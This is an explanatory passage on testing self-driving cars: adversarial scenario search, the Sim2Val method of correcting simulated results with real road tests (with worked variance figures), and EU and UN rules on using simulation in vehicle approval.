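*Adversarial search* looks for failures without trying to match how often they happen in real traffic. An algorithm varies the details of a scene, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast they walk, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. Within hours, it can find a failure that random traffic would hardly ever produce.

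The number of failures found depends on how long the search runs, so it is not a failure rate. Borg and colleagues found 229 safety violations when they tested a pedestrian-warning system in PreScan. They would probably have found more if they had searched for longer, although the system would have been no more dangerous.

The number of distinct failures a search finds can rank two cars in the wrong order. Suppose car A fails in one situation that occurs every day, while car B fails in 50 situations that each occur once a century. A search would probably find more distinct failures in car B, but car A is far more dangerous. To turn a list of failures into a rate, researchers need the probability of each situation and an estimate of how many failures the search missed. If the search finds no failures, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor.

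Search is much better for showing that a reward function has a visible fault. It only has to find one case where the function gives a collision a higher score than braking in time, however rare the situation.

### Combining road tests with simulation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a few expensive real tests to correct a large number of cheap simulated ones. They start with n situations that the car has met both on the road and in simulation. F is a measurement from the road, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and G is the same measurement from the simulator. They then simulate k more situations of the same kind that have no matching road test. Their estimate of the average on the road is

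estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG over the k extra runs

Statisticians call G a *control variate*. Suppose the simulator makes every gap between cars a metre too large. The extra metre appears in both averages of G, once with a minus sign and once with a plus, so it cancels. The method can therefore correct this kind of simulator error, which more simulated runs alone can't do.

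The number β determines how much the estimate relies on the simulator. The best value is

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

where Cov is the covariance, which is large when F and G tend to rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. With this β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/n × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the part in brackets gives the benefit. If the simulator's results have no correlation with the road, the benefit is zero.

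One of the squared correlations that Luo and colleagues report is 0.568. It comes from scenes at junctions in nuPlan, with a rule-based planner and no learned reward. Both kinds of test were simulations. Cheap open-loop runs took the place of the simulator, and expensive closed-loop runs took the place of the road. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the part in brackets is

1 − 1,320/1,885 × 0.568 = 0.60

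The variance falls by 40%, and the margin of error, which depends on its square root, falls by 22%. The 565 expensive tests are then as informative as about 940 would be without the cheap ones. Unlimited extra runs would reduce the margin of error by only 34%, because the correlation limits what they can add.

The method did much better in a test with a real car. NVIDIA's team rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and let the same driving policy drive the last eight seconds of each scene. Simulated and real results had a correlation above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. The variance fell by 70% to 83%. At junctions, 138 real tests and 781 extra simulated ones estimated the distance to other vehicles as well as 807 real tests alone would have.

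A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee the same in another. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and simulation hardly helped. Training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but this used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the variance fell by only 6%.

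The method's main limitation for safety is that it estimates averages. Luo and colleagues stress that rare, severe outcomes need separate testing. If F counts crashes and none of the 138 real tests ends in one, F is zero in every test. The covariance is then zero, so β is zero and the simulated runs drop out of the estimate. The formulas give a crash rate of zero with zero variance, as if the result were certain, although the rule of three excludes only crash rates above about 2% per test.

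The method also assumes that the real and simulated situations come from the same mix that the car will meet in use, but test teams often seek out difficult cases. The road measurements have to come from the policy under test, so a team that trains a policy on a new learned reward would need new road tests, though it could use data from earlier policies to choose β.

### What regulators require

The EU regulation lets the manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, provided it can justify them. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of driving as an indicative figure for market introduction. By the rule of three, showing this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night. A manufacturer that adopts the figure therefore has to rely on other evidence, including simulation.

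The text adopted in 2022 allows simulation in approval tests, but the tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness physical tests that suit the vehicle's operational design domain. These include roundabouts, junctions with different rights of way, changing speed limits and a stop signalled by a police officer. CARLA's driving score doesn't cover police stops. The car must also follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives, even if it could avoid collisions without following them.

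Before simulated results can count, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation software is credible for the purpose. Among other things, it must document:

- the data it used to validate and calibrate the models
- the simulator's assumptions, known limitations and sources of uncertainty
- why the remaining mismatch with reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
- the scenarios it used to validate the simulator, and their limits
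- how much the results of models with random elements vary

It must also keep every version of the software that produced data for certification, and show that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent. The result of this assessment determines what the simulator can be used for. A Bench2Drive score alone would fall well short of these requirements, because it includes no comparison between CARLA and the streets where the car is meant to drive.

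The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the changes added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on how many vehicles could be approved.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human, and virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and keep monitoring the cars after release. This monitoring partly answers the problem Kalra and Paddock raised, because cars in service can cover distances that a test fleet can't, but it exposes the public to any remaining danger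 while manufacturers collect this evidence.

UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles, has a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement. The Global Technical Regulation requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance figure that every car must reach. A low simulated crash rate would therefore be one piece of evidence in the safety case.

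Authorities may also use simulation in their own checks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 European Commission proposal to explain the draft UN Regulation. Under the proposal, assessors could confirm a manufacturer's claims with virtual tests that fall within the simulator's scope and capability. A June proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

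UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but the secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles gave the date as January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The United States and the United Kingdom supported the rules, but that doesn't make the global text US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published while the text was still a draft, explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why to the UN forum in writing.
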